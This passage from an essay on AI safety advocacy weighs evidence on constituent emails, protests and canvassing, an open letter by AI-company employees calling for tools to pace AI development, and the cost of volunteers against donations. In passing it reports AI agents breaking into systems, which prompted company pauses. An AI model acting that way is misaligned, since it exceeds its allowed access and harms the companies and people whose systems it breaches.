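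ControlAI's emails seem to have had a much smaller effect. Even if all of the 5 to 10 lawmakers were MPs, they would be only about 1% of the House of Commons. But ControlAI asked them to sign a public statement on an unfamiliar subject, which probably takes more persuasion than a vote on smoking. The estimate also doesn't come from an experiment, though ControlAI could run one by randomly choosing half of the MPs and asking only their constituents to write. If about 7% of MPs would sign without the emails, the experiment could reliably detect an increase of about six percentage points, but it would probably miss an increase of one or two.

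Protests are harder to randomise, but chance differences in rainfall can partly substitute for random assignment. Andreas Madestam and three colleagues (2013) studied the first nationwide rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, on 15 April 2009. They compared places that were equally likely to have rain that day. Rain reduced attendance but should have had no other effect on an election 18 months later. In places that stayed dry, the local movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Madestam and colleagues estimated that each extra protester led to several extra Republican votes.

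A protest can do more than express its participants' views, partly because people who meet there go on to organise. But the Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, who could vote for major-party candidates who largely agreed with them. If each person at a march of 300 brought in ten votes, those 3,000 votes would be spread over many constituencies, most of them with no candidate running on AI safety. A participant in the July march in San Francisco told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough, but could encourage people to contact their representatives. This may be their most useful effect, and organisers could easily check how many marchers make contact.

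The evidence on canvassing for a candidate is less promising. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on visits, calls, letters and advertisements. Their best estimate was that these have no effect, on average, on which candidate people support in American general elections, where most voters already know which party they prefer. Campaign contact did persuade some voters in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels help people less. Volunteers may therefore have more influence in primaries like Alex Bores's than in the general elections that follow.

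Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on whether AI safety protests or messages change how lawmakers vote. For now, the best-supported method is a personal message from a constituent to a legislator who is about to vote on a specific bill.

### A letter from inside the companies

Some people's unpaid work has much more influence because of their jobs. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signers included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* also lists Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei.

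The signers wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. So people could sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed yet.

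Gold (2026) collected the companies' reactions in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately reply.

The letter's influence is hard to separate from the attack's. Sam Altman said on a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach had rattled him and that he called it the first he had felt "viscerally". The companies' pauses that summer also followed break-ins by their own AI agents.

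The US government has so far done little of what the signers asked. In June, before the letter, President Trump created a voluntary process for reviewing new models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that he later announced plans for an AI Force and an official to lead federal AI policy. But in September he told the United Nations that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The White House Accord that six companies signed that month sets no limit on speed.

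In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than the letter by proposing a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. An OpenAI safety researcher publicly supported it. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to advance because it conflicts with the policies of Trump and the Republican majority in Congress.

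The letter may still have helped, even without government action. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed it, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate. A company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but not know whether they would. When senior people at several rivals sign the same request, each company learns that the others have similar worries and that they all know this about each other, which makes an agreement easier to propose. An outsider's signature would reveal much less, so employees of AI companies should consider how they can use their position before they compare options for donating.

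### What volunteers cost

Volunteers are unpaid, but somebody has to choose them, explain the work, check it and finish what they abandon. Even AI Safety Camp needs at least $60,000 a year.

When volunteers leave early, organisers spend more time on selection and training for each one who stays. Suppose the organisers of EleutherAI's 2025 programme spent five hours selecting and training each of its 142 participants. That would total 710 hours, or about seven for each of the 99 who stayed. EleutherAI considered its retention surprisingly good and expected it to be lower the next year. If only 50 had stayed, the total would have been about 14 hours for each of them. This time may come from the field's few experienced researchers.

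Campaigns can also turn people against their cause. Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent protests by black Americans in the 1960s were linked to more votes for the Democrats nearby, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans, possibly by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. The AI safety marches have been far milder than the violent protests, but the crowd in San Francisco chanted expletives about Altman and Amodei, two of the people whose cooperation they were asking for. Nobody knows whether tactics like this help or hurt.

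### Giving an hour or giving an hour's pay

Someone who could do more paid work has an alternative to volunteering, which is to work the extra hours and donate the money. Whether this does more good depends on four quantities:

- *w*, what the person takes home for an extra hour of paid work;
- *c*, what it costs the organisation to employ someone for an hour;
- *v*, how much an hour of volunteering achieves, as a fraction of an hour of staff time;
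- *s*, how many hours of staff time each volunteer hour uses up.

Donating an hour's pay buys *w*/*c* hours of staff time. Volunteering for an hour adds *v* − *s*. So volunteering is better if

*v* − *s* > *w*/*c*

AISafety.com's budget gives a rough value for *c*. If its 1.25 salaried employees work 1,800 hours a year for each full-time job, that makes 2,250 hours for $100,000, or about $44 an hour including other expenses. Suppose a volunteer needs 12 minutes of staff time for every hour, so that *s* is 0.2:

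| Take-home pay for an extra hour | Staff hours that an hour's pay would buy | How much an hour of volunteering must achieve to be better (in staff hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (no extra paid work available) | 0 | 0.20 |
| $15 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| $40 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| $100 | 2.27 | 2.47 |

A student who could earn $15 an hour should volunteer if they are a little more than half as productive as the staff. A lawyer who takes home $100 an hour should usually donate the money, unless the organisation needs legal help that would cost it much more than $44 an hour.

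The first row applies to many employees, because they have a fixed salary and can't sell another five hours a week. They can donate part of their salary and also volunteer in the evenings. An hour of volunteering is worthwhile for them if it saves the organisation more time than it uses up and is a better use of the evening than resting or spending time with family.

The calculation also assumes that the organisation can turn money into staff time. If it can't find anyone to hire, another $10,000 may go unspent, and a skilled volunteer is worth more than the table suggests. But the same shortage makes time spent on supervision harder to replace. If the only person who can check a beginner's work is a senior researcher whose hour is worth five ordinary staff hours, 12 minutes of checking for each volunteer hour uses the equivalent of a full staff hour, and a volunteer who is less productive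 than the staff takes away more than they add. Before starting, a volunteer can ask who will check the work and what that person would otherwise be doing.
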